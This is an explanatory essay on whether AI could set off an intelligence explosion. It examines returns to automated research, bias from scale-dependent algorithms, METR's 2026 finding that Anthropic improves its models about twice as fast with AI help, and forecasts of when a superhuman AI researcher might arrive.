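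AI research has similar limits. Many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run faster. A million AIs doing research would also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work. They would have some advantages, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records instantly. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

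He concludes that an explosion depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual predictions hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. An r above 1 would then be necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed hardware.

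There is little evidence on which of these is most likely. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. This could mean that extra AI effort was redundant, or that the remaining ideas were too hard for those agents. Trammell suggests testing which explanation is right by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time.

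### Does software progress need growing compute?

Scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits grow with training compute, pose the most direct challenge to the estimates of r. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, does little for small models but is important for large ones. If much of the measured progress came from innovations like this, past growth in compute inflated that progress, and r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

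One of the four sources behind Tadepalli's efficiency estimate separates the gains that depend on scale from those that don't. The latter come to only about 9% a year, and using them alone would reduce his r from 1.07 to about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a better algorithm helps only when there is enough compute to use it. In that case, automating research would produce a burst of progress that stopped until the company got more chips.

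Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the bias exists but thinks it is probably small. The size of the bias depends on how much compute grew between the two sets of algorithms that researchers compare. Compute grows by many orders of magnitude over a decade, but Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, and compute hardly grows in that time.

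He illustrates this with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it uses new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and calculates that the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the result. The new algorithms therefore look about three times as efficient. To remove the bias, the company should test the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the new algorithms are really 2.5 times as efficient at fixed compute.

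Even the small difference between 3 and 2.5 matters because r is close to its threshold. On the logarithmic scale used to calculate r, the corrected gain is about five sixths of the original, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 1.0. Davidson's argument is about companies' unpublished figures. Published estimates often use data spanning a decade or more, so growth in compute may have inflated them much more.

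The calculation also doesn't explain why researchers found the new algorithms. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may give researchers a new set of algorithms to discover, including easy ones that nobody has found yet. If so, even a fair test at last year's scale would overstate how fast researchers could keep finding improvements without more chips.

On the other hand, past researchers had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount of compute, because they expected to have more every year. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might search differently and find improvements that work well in smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought adds that if each scale has its own set of algorithms, past progress is a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or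 slower. If an explosion began after companies had reached 10³² FLOP, there might be many algorithms left to find that don't work at today's scale.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to correct the estimates. A company could start by training a model with its newest algorithms and the previous year's compute. It could then calculate how much compute the old algorithms would need to match that model. Repeating this every year would show whether software keeps improving at the same rate when the compute for each comparison stays fixed.

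## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

AI is probably already speeding up its own improvement at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. This is the most direct evidence so far on the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. But the estimate covers one company and one year, and Anthropic withheld much of the underlying data.

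### What METR found inside the company

A small team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment. METR took no payment from Anthropic. The team didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models but saw their scores and the dates when most employees got access to them.

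The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
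| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is too narrow to be the main guide because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index's units are conventional, so stretching parts of the scale changes how much steeper the later slope looks. At the bottom of METR's range, the acceleration almost disappears.

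METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes its best models harder to distinguish.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the large model Mythos in spring 2026, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models don't fit that account. But progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well.

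### Which part is due to AI?

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a steeper rise in scores only if that growth had sped up. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

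Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much.

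METR kept control of its conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to think the conclusions are wrong. But Anthropic redacted the parts that matter most for takeoff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and that Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

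Ruling out training compute still leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

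If AI triples what researchers get done and the company also triples their compute, software progress triples. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Multiplying METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration by 55% would reduce it from 80% to 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

The argument depends on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and confirming that the company did it would require its own records. If he is right, though, the recent speed-up is a poor guide to what would happen with a fixed amount of hardware.

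### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

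Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

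In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. The statement is therefore evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect, but it does not confirm METR's measurement.

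### How much faster do researchers work?

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra reasons in three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
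2. Better software requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work about nine times as fast for software to improve three times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold.

She estimates the result of the second step at between four and nine, allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures. A tenfold speed-up is more than hiring ten times as many people would achieve. She compares the speed-up to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside.

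Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In a follow-up, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the follow-up likely underestimates its effect.

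Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated the speed-up from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under these assumptions, the simplest economic model makes research output proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

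He then varied how easily code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work.

| Can code replace other work? | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free most of their time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the extra code.

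The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 gives 4.4. With that number, a more cautious version of Kwa's model, in which AI helps less with important code, gives a speed-up of about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. A reader commenting under Kwa's essay found that AI made it easier to test product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

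Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Research also requires compute, so under Greenblatt's formula even a 2.8-fold speed-up of researchers would make software progress only about 1.8 times as fast. These figures are for the spring and cover only help with coding. The speed-up of researchers would still have had to grow about fourfold by October to reach Cotra's tenfold, so either AI became far more useful over the summer or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

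The evidence from OpenAI is more limited. Jaeho Lee and Kwa examined 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for Epoch AI. They asked language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors merged more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so AI must have helped if the estimates are accurate. But Epoch AI treats the results as only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

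### One acceleration or two?

In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for Mythos, which made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested a much larger model and a rise in training compute that the company couldn't keep repeating. METR's compute data and the strong models that followed have since weakened the case for a fluke or an unrepeatable rise in compute.

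Later evidence better supports the idea that Anthropic was catching up. In April, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of AI progress. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

Several curves that bend upwards continuously fit the data nearly as well, so the result is not decisive, but it is consistent with a single change of pace when reasoning training arrived.

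The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, applies this to METR's finding. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, and AI assistance need not have contributed much to its speedup.

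Two other results fit this explanation. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and the record score on Epoch AI's public index rose at almost the same yearly rate after GPT-5 as before it. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 is also compatible with it. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's evidence on this is largely redacted.

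### A faster pace or a rising one?

Even if METR is right about everything, one change of slope over one year can't show that software progress will keep accelerating. If the compute needed for a given score used to halve every eight months and now halves every four, software is still improving exponentially, only twice as fast. An explosion requires the halving time to keep shrinking.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (September 2026) argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expected very rapid progress, and accepted that he could be wrong.

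A simple calculation connects his estimate with METR's. If each point the index would have gained without AI's help makes AI useful enough to add another half point, that half point then adds a quarter, and so on, for a total of two points.

| Extra progress from each point | Resulting speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 points | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 points | 2 times |
| 0.8 points | 5 times |
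| 1 point or more | No limit |

A feedback loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would therefore double the pace of progress but not increase it further. If Naam measures strength in the same way, his estimate corresponds to the first two rows, a speed-up of 11% to 25%. METR's figures imply that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which corresponds to 0.4 points. The loop would then be two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but still less than half as strong as needed for an explosion.

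The calculation assumes that the loop's strength is constant and that its effects have had time to take full effect. Neither is likely to be true, because AI became much more useful to researchers during 2026. The loop's strength could already be above 0.4, and it could pass 1 if models keep taking over more of the research. For now, METR finds that AI cannot on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

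The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the loop to strengthen quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note that the 1.7 from METR's report puts AI's effect on progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a rapid takeoff. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. In August, the group member with the earliest forecast gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

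| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress any further, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a strengthening feedback loop. It relies heavily on METR's estimate, which Lifland and colleagues say was the biggest reason they changed their minds. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either the model was wrong or the estimate is too high, and the group could not firmly conclude where the model had failed.

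Matching the model to the new figure also favours versions in which AI's effect grows very fast, because those versions reach 1.7 so early. When the group added the condition that AI was already making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, the forecast moved later, because the growth since then looked less steep.

The new pace may be hard to maintain. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the rate at twice its old level. If that help stops growing, the rate should gradually fall. If it grows only fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about their present rate through 2027. The AI Futures Project forecasts that they will be rising much faster before the year ends.
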